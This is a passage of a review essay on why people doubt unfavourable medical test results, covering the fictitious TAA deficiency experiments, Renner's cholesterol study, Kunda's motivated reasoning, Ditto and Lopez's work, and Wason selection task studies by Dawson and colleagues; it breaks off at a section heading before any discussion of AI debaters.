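# Why people doubt unwelcome medical test results, and whether they would doubt an AI debater in the same way

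## The invented enzyme test and the question it was built to answer

In the 1980s, psychologists invented an enzyme disorder, thioamine acetylase (TAA) deficiency, so that they could give people a medical test result in the laboratory and observe their reactions. In the usual version, researchers tell participants that the deficiency raises the risk of pancreatic disease and give them a simple saliva test. Each participant then receives, at random, an unfavourable result (they have the deficiency) or a favourable one (they do not). People who receive the unfavourable result tend to rate the test as less accurate and the disorder as less serious. Renner's *Biased Reasoning* cites 1986 work by Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle for this pattern.

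Doubting unwelcome results is often called motivated skepticism, which means examining information more critically because one does not want its conclusion to be true. The term implies that not wanting the conclusion causes the extra scrutiny, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

### One participant's session

*The Impact and Desirability of News of Risk for Schizophrenia* (Alder, Young and colleagues, 2013) describes in detail one version of the session, run with psychology students at the University of Otago in New Zealand. The student first reads an information sheet with false information about TAA deficiency. Depending on the group, the sheet links the deficiency to schizophrenia, cancer, depression or no disease. If it names a disease, the experimenter later says that the deficiency raises the risk of that disease tenfold. The student also hears that the deficiency itself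 is harmless and has no symptoms. After a mood questionnaire and an interview about mental health, the experimenter explains the test and adds that an unfavourable result is unlikely, since only 1 person in 15 has the deficiency.

The student takes a mouthful of water and spits it into a cup after five seconds. The experimenter dips a test strip into the cup, leaves it in front of the student and carries on with other tasks. The water contains a little glucose, not enough to taste, and the strip is a glucose pad cut from an ordinary urine test. The result is therefore always unfavourable, and the experimenter expresses mild surprise.

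The student then takes a memory test, which fits the study's supposed purpose and gives him or her time to absorb the news. After 25 minutes the student fills in more questionnaires and gives a saliva sample so that the researchers can measure the stress hormone cortisol. In the debriefing, the experimenter explains that TAA deficiency is fictitious and shows how the trick works. The student says whether he or she had believed in the disorder and rates how distressing the news was.

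Every student in this study received bad news, because Alder and colleagues wanted to compare reactions to different diseases. A study of doubt also needs people who receive good news. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment with a simple way to create both groups. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of it. Participants put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched for it to turn green. The experimenter had told some of them that green meant they had the enzyme deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was plain paper and never changed colour, so both groups saw the same evidence and differed only in what they had been told it meant.

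The cover story varies between laboratories. In experiments by Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Health Screening*, it involved an experimenter in medical scrubs and a disorder that affects one adult in five and can lead to early death. Such differences make studies harder to compare, because a result is more surprising if 1 person in 15 receives it than if 1 in 5 does, and an enzyme deficiency that can lead to early death is more frightening than a harmless one.

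### Why researchers invented a disease

Howell and Shepperd, in *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance*, give several reasons for using a fictitious disease. People bring personal knowledge, family history and known risk factors to a real disease, and these can obscure whatever the experimenter is trying to study. TAA deficiency is invented, so participants have no such background with it. The experimenter can also hold its severity and treatability constant, or change one feature while leaving the rest alone, and can choose symptoms to suit the sample. Howell and Shepperd modelled the symptoms on endometriosis for two studies of young women and on type 2 diabetes for a third study that included men.

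The greatest advantage of an invented test for studying doubt is that researchers can assign results at random, so the groups receiving good and bad results start out alike on average. Renner instead gave people at a community health screening in Berlin their actual cholesterol readings, after asking what they expected. Of the 413 people who received an unfavourable reading at the first screening, 285 (69%) had expected one, compared with 78 (44%) of the 177 who received a favourable reading. Because the two groups already differed in their expectations, those expectations might explain any difference in how they rated the test.

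The same position appears in a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, for a programme of experiments on illness behaviour. According to the abstract, most psychological research on how people think about illness had relied on surveys and correlational data, but every study in the new programme would be a laboratory experiment.

### What researchers measure

Researchers have looked for doubt in ratings, in behaviour and in the explanations that people offer. The main measures are these:

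| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived test accuracy | A rating of how likely the result is to be correct | Doubt about the test itself; the commonest measure |
| Perceived seriousness | A rating of how grave a threat the condition poses | Playing down the condition, whatever the person thinks of the test |
| Perceived prevalence | An estimate of how many people have the condition | Whether the person regards the condition as common, and so as less alarming |
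| Time taken to accept the result | How long the person waits before treating the result as final | The decision criterion, meaning the amount of evidence a person requires before accepting a conclusion |
| Rechecking | Repeat tests, or further looks at the strip | Reluctance to settle for the first answer |
| Alternative explanations | Causes other than the condition that the person suggests for the result | A search for grounds to set the result aside |

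The categories overlap in practice. Renner measured perceived accuracy by asking whether the cholesterol result was false and whether it reflected a temporary fluctuation. Renner averaged the two answers because they were closely correlated (.69 at the first screening), but a person who suspects a fluctuation is offering an alternative explanation and may think the machine works properly.

The measures also don't always change together. In *Coping With Health Threat*, Croyle and Hunt (1991) gave undergraduates an unfavourable result alongside an actor posing as another participant. Students worried less when the actor made light of the deficiency, but what they intended to do about it depended on the actor's own test result, which changed how common they thought the deficiency was. A low rating of concern is therefore poor evidence that a person will ignore the result.

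Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Alder and colleagues saw students double-check the strip, reread the information sheet and ask what "benign" meant, and some attributed the result to stress. All of these students had unfavourable results, so we cannot tell from the observations whether bad news made them check more than good news would have. Checking can also be reasonable, since a person who may be ill has more to lose from a mistake.

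### Describing a test and its results

The chance that an unfavourable test result is right depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition, which was 1 in 15 for TAA deficiency in the Otago study. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. The Otago students heard a figure only for the base rate, so they had to guess how often the strip made mistakes.

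Papers in this literature use "positive" and "negative" in opposite senses. Alder and colleagues use "positive" as a doctor would, for a result that indicates the deficiency, while Renner uses it for feedback that a person's cholesterol level is healthy. The terms "unfavourable", for a result indicating that the person has the condition, and "favourable", for one indicating that the person does not, avoid this confusion.

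### Three explanations

Psychologists have offered three main accounts of why people doubt unwelcome results. The defence view is that people play down these results to protect their peace of mind or their view of themselves. The quantity-of-processing view, which Ditto and colleagues developed, is that people think more about unwelcome information than welcome information and so notice more of its flaws. The expectation view is that people doubt a result because it is unlikely given what they already believed.

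The basic experiment cannot show which of the three views is right, because all three predict that a healthy student who learns of a deficiency will rate the test as less accurate than a student who learns that all is well. The deficiency affects 1 person in 15, so the news is improbable as well as unwelcome, and the student is likely to think about it harder than one who gets good news. To separate these factors, an experiment has to change how expected the result is, or how good the test is, without changing whether the news is good or bad.

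Renner sets out the accuracy ratings that several rival accounts predict. If people are defending themselves, they should give unfavourable results lower ratings whether or not they expected them and whether or not the evidence is solid. On the quantity-of-processing view, people with unfavourable results should tell a sound test from a shaky one, while people with favourable results should hardly notice the difference. When the test is sound, the two groups should accept their results about equally. The expectation view predicts that people doubt results that surprise them, so they should also doubt an unexpected favourable result and have little doubt about an expected unfavourable one.

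Even a clear result of this kind can leave the motive uncertain. Renner bases the pattern of doubt following surprise on a theory that people want their beliefs about themselves to be consistent, because consistency makes life feel predictable and under control. On that theory, the doubt still comes from a wish, but for consistency rather than good news. Evidence that people think harder is also ambiguous. Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, which lead people to reason in the ways they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to reason in the ways most likely to yield the conclusion they want. People who want to be accurate also put in more effort and attend to information more carefully. A student who has just learned of a possible health risk has good reason to want the correct answer, so extra thought does not by itself show that the student is looking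 for a reason to reject the result.

### Limits of the method

The method depends on lying to people about their health. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires researchers who deceive participants to debrief them, with a full explanation of the hypothesis, the deception and the reasons for it. An invented disease has an ethical advantage over false news about a real one because, as Alder and colleagues point out, participants who learn that TAA deficiency is fictitious no longer have an objective reason to think they are at risk. The Otago ethics committee still closely monitored the outcomes for the first ten participants, and the researchers excluded people with a history of psychological disorder, which probably removed some of those whom bad news would have upset most.

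Most of the samples are students. The Otago participants had a mean age of 21, and in Howell and Shepperd's three studies the mean was 18 or 19. Young, healthy people have little experience of serious diagnoses and good reason to think an unfavourable result unlikely, so surprise is a particular problem in these samples. Renner's participants had a mean age of 45 and received real results that could affect their lives, but they were not randomly assigned to those results.

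Some participants do not believe the story. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, describe the concern that deception makes participants suspicious, leads them to second-guess the experimenter and so distorts their behaviour. Howell and Shepperd found only four doubters among about 260 participants in three studies, but 16 of about 160 students in the Otago study said that they had not believed the deficiency was genuine. Alder and colleagues asked the students after revealing the trick, so the true figure could be lower than a tenth if some were reluctant to admit that it had fooled them. It could also be higher if others gave the answer that they thought the experimenter wanted.

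Both teams dropped the disbelievers from their analyses. That is sensible in a study of stress or information avoidance, but riskier in a study of doubt. If an unfavourable result makes people more likely to reject the whole story, dropping those who reject it removes the strongest doubters from the group that received it and hardly anyone from the other. The remaining groups are then not quite random, and the measured difference in doubt will be too small.

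It is also unclear how threatening participants find the news. In the Otago study, average negative mood in all four groups was slightly lower 25 minutes after the result than at the start of the session. Neither mood nor cortisol differed reliably between students told of a raised risk of cancer, schizophrenia or depression and those told only of a harmless deficiency. Yet some students frowned, blushed or bit their nails, and after the debriefing the three risk groups remembered the news as more distressing than the fourth group did. A mild threat would be a particular problem for the defence view, because people who doubt their results without feeling threatened may be doing so for some reason other than self-defence.

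## The view that people doubt bad results to protect themselves

Most people want to be healthy and to think of themselves as healthy, and an unfavourable test result threatens both. On the defence view, people find fault with the result because a faulty result is less upsetting than an accurate one. Croyle, Sun and Hart proposed a version of this argument in 1997. As Gamp and Renner summarise it in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback* (2016), people who learn they have a raised risk of disease belittle the information to keep a favourable sense of their own health.

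Gamp and Renner call it a very robust finding, across many diseases and many kinds of people, that people accept high-risk results less readily than low-risk ones. They note that psychologists commonly regard this as clear-cut evidence of self-defensive denial. As Renner describes this view, people reason in ways that support good results and undermine bad ones, in both cases to think well of themselves.

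### How doubt could reduce a threat

An unfavourable result is alarming only if the test is right and the condition is dangerous. Students whose test strip has just indicated TAA deficiency can therefore feel safer by deciding that the strip is unreliable or that the deficiency does little harm. They can also decide that the deficiency is common, and so less alarming.

Rejecting the test removes the whole threat, since people who believe they do not have the deficiency need not care how dangerous it is. Playing down the deficiency removes only part of the threat, but even someone who accepts the diagnosis can do it. Croyle, Sun and Louie made a similar distinction in 1993 between whether people accept a result as fact and what they think it implies for them. Renner used this distinction in the Berlin cholesterol study. Besides the questions about accuracy, Renner asked people how serious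 a threat their cholesterol level was and how worried they felt, and averaged the two answers. Renner asked separately whether they needed to do something to lower their cholesterol.

In 1986, Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle found that participants with unfavourable results doubted the test and played down the disorder. Their ratings are group averages, so the participants who doubted the test may not have been the ones who played down the disorder.

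The seriousness ratings support the defence view especially well. People may have good grounds for doubting a surprising result, but doubting the test alone should not have changed participants' opinion of how serious TAA deficiency is, because its danger does not depend on who has it. The defence view explains the change, because people who may have a disorder would like it to be mild.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes a comparable shift in a 1960 experiment outside medicine. McGuire persuaded people that certain events were more likely than they had thought. They then came to see those events as more desirable, presumably because they wanted to believe that the future would be pleasant. They also raised their opinion of logically related matters that McGuire's messages had not mentioned, which suggests that they were trying to keep their beliefs consistent. An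 unfavourable medical result likewise makes an unpleasant event seem more likely, and a person who wants a pleasant future has the same reason to decide that the event would not be so bad.

### From an invented enzyme to real conditions

Participants can easily doubt an invented disorder because they have no experience of it or its test. If people doubted bad results only under these conditions, the finding would be weak evidence about patients.

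Researchers have found similar reactions to tests for real conditions. Renner cites Croyle's 1990 experiment on blood pressure and the first of two cholesterol studies that Croyle, Sun and Louie published in 1993. McCaul, Thiesse-Duffy and Wilson found the pattern with gum disease in 1992. Cioffi found it in 1991, but with a hypothetical bacterial condition.

When a condition is familiar, people probably find it easier to doubt the test result than the seriousness of the condition. Many people have heard that high cholesterol is bad for the heart, so they would struggle to persuade themselves that it is harmless. But they may know that readings vary from day to day, which gives them a good reason to discount a single bad one.

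The real conditions also bear on whether people are protecting their peace of mind or their self-image, both of which the defence view mentions. A high cholesterol reading may reflect badly on how a person eats, while an enzyme deficiency such as TAA deficiency is nobody's fault. People should therefore be more defensive about cholesterol if they mainly want to protect their self-image, whereas the size of the danger should matter more than whose fault it was if they mainly want to avoid fear. People doubt both kinds of result, so they do not seem to need a reason to blame themselves before they question one. This fits Kunda's broad definition of motivation, which includes any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning.

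People may also adjust their memories of their own habits. In a 1981 experiment by Ross, McFarland and Fletcher, people who came to believe that toothbrushing was bad for their health reported brushing less often in the recent past than people who came to believe it was good for them. Sherman and Kunda found the same pattern with caffeine in 1989. A person who remembers drinking little coffee has less to fear from news that coffee is harmful, just as a person who doubts the test strip has less to fear from its result.

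Kunda considers another explanation for these memory results. Participants may have changed their attitude to toothbrushing without noticing, and then used the new attitude to guess how often they had brushed when they couldn't remember. If so, the wish to be healthy did not directly affect what they recalled. Kunda finds this plausible for the toothbrushing experiment, because Ross and colleagues tried to keep participants from noticing that their attitudes had changed. They asked about the habit in what appeared to be a separate study and never asked about attitudes. Sherman and Kunda took no such precautions, so the explanation fits the caffeine result less well.

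### Why people question the test instead of simply denying the result

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning explains why people criticise the test instead of just deciding that they are healthy. People who want to reach a particular conclusion also try to be rational, so they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They adopt the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. Kunda says this gives them an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

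Wanting a conclusion to be true affects how people search for reasons. They go through their memories for facts and rules of inference that would support it, and they may combine what they find into new theories. In Kunda's example, a person who hopes to do well academically may recall more past successes than failures, and may develop a theory about why someone with their personality is likely to succeed. Each memory may be accurate and the theory may be sensible, but the person has drawn on only part of what they know and does not realise it. With a different goal, the same person might find equally good reasons for the opposite conclusion.

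For example, a student with an unfavourable TAA result might remember a relative whose first test turned out to be wrong, and might recall sleeping badly and drinking coffee that morning. From these memories, the student could theorise that tiredness or coffee had upset the strip. This would not feel like cheating, because a careful person might mention the same things. But if the same strip had given a favourable result, the student would have had no reason to think about the relative or the coffee.

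The theory therefore predicts that people will doubt the test, since a neutral observer could criticise some of its features. It also predicts that most people will not disbelieve it completely, because a wish can change which evidence comes to mind, but the evidence still has to exist. Kunda expects people to accept many unwelcome conclusions, and notes that they appear to do so when the arguments for them are strong.

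Much of the evidence for this limit comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. In a typical experiment, researchers get people to say or do something that goes against their attitudes. People then usually shift their attitudes only part of the way towards matching the behaviour, even though a complete shift would be the easiest way to remove the conflict. In an experiment that Linder, Cooper and Jones published in 1967, participants who had endorsed a law limiting free speech were less opposed to it than a comparison group, but still opposed it.

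Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment shows roughly how large these shifts are. Participants did a boring task and then told someone else that it was very enjoyable and a lot of fun. They rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 among participants who had not praised it. Their attitude had shifted from slight dislike to slight liking, far short of what they had said.

People's beliefs about their own personalities change in the same limited way. In a 1990 experiment, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some introverts and extraverts to believe that extraversion was beneficial, and others to believe that introversion was. Both introverts and extraverts described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait. But the extraverts still saw themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had heard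 praised. In another experiment, Dunning, Story and Tan told people that either social skills or task skills were the key to success in business. People then rated themselves more highly on those skills, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Small changes in a rating do not show how people arrived at them. To study the memory search itself, Sanitioso and colleagues asked participants to recall episodes from their own lives. Those who believed that introversion was desirable recalled more episodes of introverted behaviour and tended to recall them first. In a further study, people with this belief were also quicker to produce introverted memories, and slower to produce extraverted ones, than people who believed that extraversion was desirable. Kunda regards this as more direct evidence that a wish affects what people recall. Kunda's discussion of memory search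 includes no comparable evidence from medical testing, so applying these findings to the student and the strip is an inference.

Many people rate themselves above average on desirable traits, and Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg showed in 1989 that they do this more when a trait can mean several things. For example, people can all consider themselves unusually sensitive if each defines sensitivity by the qualities they already have. The tendency weakened when the researchers asked participants to use specific definitions.

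The saliva test is similarly ambiguous. The Otago students had to guess how often the strip made mistakes, so they could choose an error rate that suited them. If Kunda is right, people who are clearly told that the test hardly ever fails should be less able to doubt an unfavourable result, however much they want to.

This changes what counts as evidence against the defence view. On Renner's reading of the view, people who accept a bad result from a good test and reject one from a poor test are not defending themselves. On Kunda's version, they may be. People can find a justification for doubt in a poor test but not in a good one, so their doubt should follow the quality of the evidence to some extent, even if it began with a wish for the result to be wrong. Kunda's version is the more plausible psychology, because people plainly accept a good deal of bad news, but it is also harder to refute.

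### Whether the ratings reveal a motive

Random assignment shows that the result caused the difference in ratings, but not that people gave those ratings to protect themselves. Research on motivation had the same problem long before most of these experiments. According to Kunda, early researchers assumed that people can believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics such as Miller and Ross, and Nisbett and Ross, argued that every supposed example had a purely cognitive explanation. People who reached flattering conclusions about themselves might have found those conclusions more plausible, given what they already believed. Since theorists could explain any study either way, some concluded that experiments could not settle the dispute, at least in research on how people explain behaviour.

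The critics' argument applies easily to ratings of test accuracy, since healthy young people could doubt the strip simply because its result is improbable.

The seriousness ratings need a different explanation. Participants who believe that they have TAA deficiency also know that they feel fine, so they may reasonably conclude that the deficiency is milder than it sounded. Participants with a favourable result have only the researchers' description to go on. One healthy case is weak evidence about a disorder that is supposed to cause disease years later, and relying on it heavily would be a mistake in reasoning, but a person could make that mistake without any wish to feel safe.

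A comparison between two groups also leaves it unclear which group is biased. The gap in ratings is usually attributed to people with unfavourable results marking the test down, but it could also arise because people with favourable results mark it up. A pleasant answer gives them little reason to wonder how a strip of paper can detect an enzyme. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need ratings from people who had heard about the test but not yet received a result. The defence view is compatible with either explanation, because on that view people also reason in favour of good news. The difference matters in practice, because a clinic worried about patients who doubt bad results might have a bigger problem with patients who accept good results too readily.

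Good news does not always reassure people either. Weinstein and colleagues (2004) gave primary care patients a computerised estimate of their risk of developing colon cancer over the next 20 years. Gamp and Renner report that 44% of the patients believed their risk was higher than the estimate. People who wanted above all to feel healthy should have been glad to accept a low figure. A supporter of the defence view could reply that some people expect the worst to avoid disappointment. That may be true, but if people protect themselves by rejecting both bad and good news, the view is little help in predicting which results they will doubt.

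People can want to be accurate and also want a particular answer. In a 1976 experiment by Berscheid, Graziano and colleagues, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people and expected to go on a date with one of them. They paid more attention to their prospective date and remembered more about that person. They also liked their prospective date more and gave more favourable ratings, which the extra attention did not explain. Kunda suggests that the participants wanted an accurate picture of their date but also wanted that person to be nice. Patients may be in the same position, since they need to know whether they are ill and hope that they are not.

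Dissonance researchers faced the same objection. Bem proposed in 1972 that people in their experiments had limited access to their own attitudes and inferred them from what they had just done, much as an outsider would, rather than changing them to reduce discomfort. If that were the whole explanation, it should not matter whether people felt uneasy or what they thought was making them uneasy. Zanna and Cooper found that attitudes changed only when people felt aroused and could not attribute the feeling to something else. Kunda reports that most theorists accepted this as evidence that motivation was at least part of the explanation.

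Steele and Liu came closer to the idea of self-protection in 1983. When they gave people another way to boost their self-image, the usual attitude change disappeared, apparently because people who already felt good about themselves didn't need to change their beliefs.

An equivalent experiment on medical testing would give everyone the same unfavourable result, then let half of them restore their self-image in some unrelated way before rating the test. The result would be equally improbable for both halves, and they would have the same information about the strip. If people doubt the test because the result threatens their self-image, the half who restored it should doubt the test less. A second experiment could tell half the participants that the deficiency was easy to treat, which would reduce the danger without changing how likely the result was to be correct. Lower ratings of seriousness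 would be weak evidence of a motive, since a treatable disorder really is less serious. A change in the perceived accuracy of the test would be much harder to explain without one.

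## The view that people think harder about bad results

The quantity-of-processing view holds that people can reason fairly about every result they examine and still end up with biased beliefs, if they examine some results closely and barely glance at others. Like supporters of the defence view, Ditto and colleagues think that wishes influence what people conclude about their health. But they think a wish mainly changes how much thought a result gets, and doesn't necessarily change which thoughts come to mind.

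*Motivated Thinking* (Molden and Higgins, 2004), a review of research on how wishes and goals affect reasoning, also separates effects on the quality of reasoning, such as judging evidence more or less critically, from effects on its quantity. People who want to think well of themselves accept favourable evidence quickly, but they think more about unfavourable evidence and accept it hesitantly.

### How extra thought leads to doubt

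Suppose two students take the saliva test, and one gets a healthy result while the other learns of a deficiency. The first student doesn't need to do anything and soon stops thinking about the result. The second may need to see a doctor, and so keeps thinking about it. Almost any test has some weakness that a person can find by looking, and the second student soon wonders whether the sample was too small or whether a bad night's sleep affected the reading. The result then seems less conclusive, and the student wants more evidence before accepting it.

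In Kunda's version of the defence view, the second student's search is slanted towards reasons to distrust the strip. The quantity-of-processing view says that the search is longer than the first student's but not necessarily slanted, so it can also turn up reasons to trust the strip. Someone who thinks hard about a very good test should therefore recognise its quality and eventually accept even an unwelcome result. Kunda also expects strong evidence to persuade people, so the two views differ more clearly over good news. If people hardly think about welcome results, they should accept them even from a poor test. Ditto and colleagues tested this prediction in 1998 by varying the test's error rate.

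People can reach biased conclusions simply by checking bad results more than good ones. Suppose a test is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the person has the deficiency, and a repeat test is no more likely to be wrong because the first one was. Anyone who tests once and believes the result has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose people accept a favourable result at once, but repeat the test after an unfavourable one and believe the second result. A healthy person will wrongly conclude that they are ill only if both tests are wrong, which has a 1% chance. A person with the deficiency will wrongly conclude that they are healthy if the first test is wrong (10%), or if the first is right and the second is wrong (another 9%). Rechecking only bad news therefore nearly doubles the chance of missing an illness, from 10% to 19%, even though these people take each result at face value. They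 still accept correct bad news 81% of the time, so people can have this bias and be fairly realistic.

It is less clear why bad results make people think harder. They may do so because the news upsets them, and an experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan (1982), which Molden and Higgins describe, gives some support to the idea that feelings play a role. Participants took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bicycle hard, and then heard that they had done well or badly on the test. Those who heard one minute after the ride were still physically aroused but put this down to the exercise, and those who heard after nine minutes had calmed down. In both groups, people explained success and failure in much the same way. Those who heard after five minutes were still aroused but attributed the feeling to the news instead of the exercise. They showed a strong tendency to credit success to their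 ability and blame failure on bad luck.

The news should have been about equally surprising at one, five and nine minutes, so surprise alone is a poor explanation of the difference. But the researchers measured how people explained their scores, not how long they thought about them. Supporters of the defence view could also say the result supports their view.

### The experiments of Ditto and Lopez

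In the first of three experiments that Ditto and Lopez published in 1992, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, believing that they would work closely with the one they chose. They looked at the evidence one piece at a time and could stop once they had decided, so the amount they looked at showed how much they needed to reach a decision. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable student was the less intelligent of the two than to decide that he was the more intelligent.

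In Gilbert's account of this experiment, which Decision Science News reproduces, the evidence about the student's intelligence was damning. Participants who liked the student turned over many cards, apparently hoping for something good to say, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

No one's health was at stake in the experiment, which suggests that the pattern is general and does not depend on fear of illness. But the experiment shares a weakness with the medical studies. People may expect someone they dislike to be less able in other ways. If so, participants expected evidence of low intelligence as well as wanting it, and could reasonably stop sooner.

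In the other two experiments, participants took the saliva test with the paper strip that never changed colour, and decided for themselves when the result was complete. According to Gilbert, those who hoped the strip would turn green waited much longer than those who hoped it would not. Ditto and Lopez found that participants with unfavourable results were also more likely to retest themselves, cited more irregularities in their daily lives that might have affected the test, and rated the test as less accurate.

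Ditto and Lopez assigned people to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of irregularities, such as late nights and missed meals. The difference in how many they reported must come from how many they remembered or thought relevant. Either would fit the idea that people with bad news search more widely for explanations.

These measures match the steps of the theory. People given bad news spend longer on the strip, find more possible causes of error, seek more evidence and end up less convinced. However, the group differences do not establish the order of the steps. A person might decide at once that the strip must be wrong and only then look for an explanation, such as a late night, which is closer to the defence view.

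One way to test whether the extra thinking comes before the doubt is to distract people. Distraction should reduce doubt if doubt depends on extra thought, but not if people have already rejected the result. Molden and Higgins, citing 1998 work by Ditto and colleagues, report that mental distraction made people substantially less critical of unfavourable evidence. This is good evidence that at least some of the doubt comes after the thinking.

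Time is also an imperfect measure of thought, since a person can look at a test strip for a minute without thinking about the result. Kunda (1987) examined more directly how people respond to unwelcome information. Participants read an article reporting that caffeine was linked to serious health problems in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. When a similar article described only mild health problems, heavy and light consumers among the women found it equally convincing.

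Liberman and Chaiken followed this up in 1992 by giving women reports of either a strong or a weak link between caffeine and disease. The women with the most to fear were again the least convinced. They also tried hardest to find flaws in the research and identified the most weaknesses. The quantity-of-processing view predicts this, but the study did not randomly assign women to drink coffee. A woman who has drunk a lot of coffee for years and feels well has some personal evidence against a report of serious harm, but less against a report of mild harm, which she might not have noticed. Her experience could therefore also explain why women resisted only the alarming report.

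### Asking "Can I believe this?" or "Must I believe this?"

Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell University, described a similar difference in 1991. People who want a claim to be true tend to ask themselves "Can I believe this?", while those who want it to be false tend to ask "Must I believe this?" Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) explain in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that the first question requires only some supporting evidence, which exists for all but the most outlandish claims. The second requires conclusive evidence, which is rare because a critic can nearly always question how someone collected or analysed the evidence, or whether it applies to the case in hand.

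Each standard is reasonable on its own. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts require only that a claim be more likely than not, so O. J. Simpson could win a criminal trial and lose a civil one. But the law sets the standard for each kind of trial in advance, regardless of which side the judge wants to win. People who choose their standard to suit the answer they want can reach that answer more often than the evidence justifies and still feel that they have been strict.

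Dawson and colleagues take Gilovich's two questions literally. In research that was still unpublished in 2002, they asked people to choose the standard of evidence that should settle a factual issue. People who wanted to reject the claim chose a paraphrase of "Must I believe this?", and people who wanted to accept it chose a paraphrase of "Can I believe this?" In the same research, people who were reluctant to accept a claim still accepted it after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid, which supports the idea that strong evidence usually persuades people.

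Gilovich's account is similar to the quantity-of-processing view, and Dawson and colleagues cite Ditto's experiments as support. The two views differ on the order of events. Gilovich holds that a person starts with a strict standard and searches thoroughly to meet it, whereas Ditto and Lopez hold that the person starts by thinking harder, finds possible flaws and so needs more evidence. The distraction finding fits Ditto and Lopez's order a little better. If people had started with a strict standard, they should have remained unconvinced when they were too busy to examine the evidence, but distraction made them easier to convince.

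### A logic task that people solve better when they dislike the rule

If reluctance makes people look for flaws, it should help them on a problem they can solve only by looking for flaws. Dawson and colleagues used such a puzzle, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked to name exactly the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

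The answer is E and 7. The E breaks the rule if it has an odd number on the back, and the 7 breaks it if it has a vowel on the back. Nothing on the back of the 4 or the K could break the rule, because a consonant can have any number. About 20% of people get this right in a typical study. Most choose the E, but many add the 4 or leave out the 7. Wason thought this was because people look for cards that could confirm the rule, when they need the cards that could refute it.

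Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a version about early death. The students first answered 24 questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were, a trait called emotional lability. Nearly everyone gives mostly low or mostly high answers, so the students could easily see which type they were. The experimenter then described a study of Benedictine monks and Orthodox rabbis. About half the students had to test the hypothesis that every man in the study with low emotional lability had died early, and the others tested the same hypothesis about high emotional lability. The four cards read "low emotional lability", "high emotional lability", "early death" and "late death", and the students chose two.

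Some students tested a hypothesis about their own type, which implied that they might die young. Of these students, 46% chose the right pair of cards, compared with 10% of those who tested a hypothesis about the other type. The right pair was the card for the type in question and the late death card, because a man of that type who died late would refute the hypothesis. Nearly all the students picked the type card, and the groups differed in whether they also picked the late death card.

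Since the students had to choose exactly two cards, some could have solved the problem by luck. Someone who picks the right first card and then guesses has a one in three chance of choosing the late-death card. Among students who picked the right first card, 11 of the 22 who felt threatened also chose the late-death card, compared with 2 of the 15 who did not feel threatened. The threatened students did somewhat better than chance, and the unthreatened students did worse, as one would expect if they were drawn to the confirming card.

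In a second experiment, 80 undergraduates could turn over as many cards as they needed, without the help of being given a fixed number. They tested stereotypes that they or other participants had suggested, such as "All women are bad drivers" or "All Asian Americans are smart". When the stereotype was negative and about their own group, 52% solved the problem, compared with 16% when it was negative and about another group. When the stereotype was positive, 14% of the group's members and 20% of everyone else solved it.

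These comparisons rule out two simple explanations. A negative stereotype about someone else did not make people more careful, so negativity alone does not explain the effect. Knowing a lot about the group was not enough either, because members did no better on positive stereotypes about it. This second comparison is weak, though, because only 14 people tested a positive stereotype about their own group.

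Disbelief is harder to rule out as an explanation. A woman who drives well dislikes the rule that all women are bad drivers, but she also knows that it is false and has a counterexample in mind. Earlier researchers had found that people do modestly better on Wason's task when they know or strongly suspect that the rule is false. In a 1994 study by Fiedler and Hertel, participants read that a drug's manufacturer might be disreputable, then tested a claim that the drug made people immune to AIDS. The claim did not threaten them personally, but about 35% chose the right cards when the researchers also told them to look for evidence against it. The early death experiment is less open to the objection about disbelief, because students had no experience of how long monks of different temperaments live. They may still have found it implausible that their own temperament was so deadly, and Dawson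 and colleagues did not ask them how likely they thought the hypothesis was.

The results also fit poorly with the claim that people reason about bad news in the same way as good news, only more. Offering people money for the right answer makes them try harder at Wason's task, but it rarely helps them solve it. If the threatened students had only tried harder, they should have failed as often as people working for money. They seem instead to have looked for a case that would break the rule. Dawson and colleagues likewise describe the goals people bring to welcome and unwelcome claims as qualitatively different. The quantity-of-processing view can accommodate the finding if the extra thought about an unwelcome result consists mainly of looking for ways it could be wrong. But then the view no longer describes the even-handed search that distinguished it from Kunda's.

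The students with an unwelcome hypothesis reasoned correctly, while those who had nothing to fear overlooked the card that mattered. People who doubt an unfavourable medical test result may likewise be asking sensible questions that everyone should ask. If so, the larger mistake is to accept favourable results without asking them. Dawson and colleagues do not claim that dislike makes people better at logic. They think their participants felt that the rule could not be right, and did not consciously set out to look for refutations.

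### Other reasons to look twice

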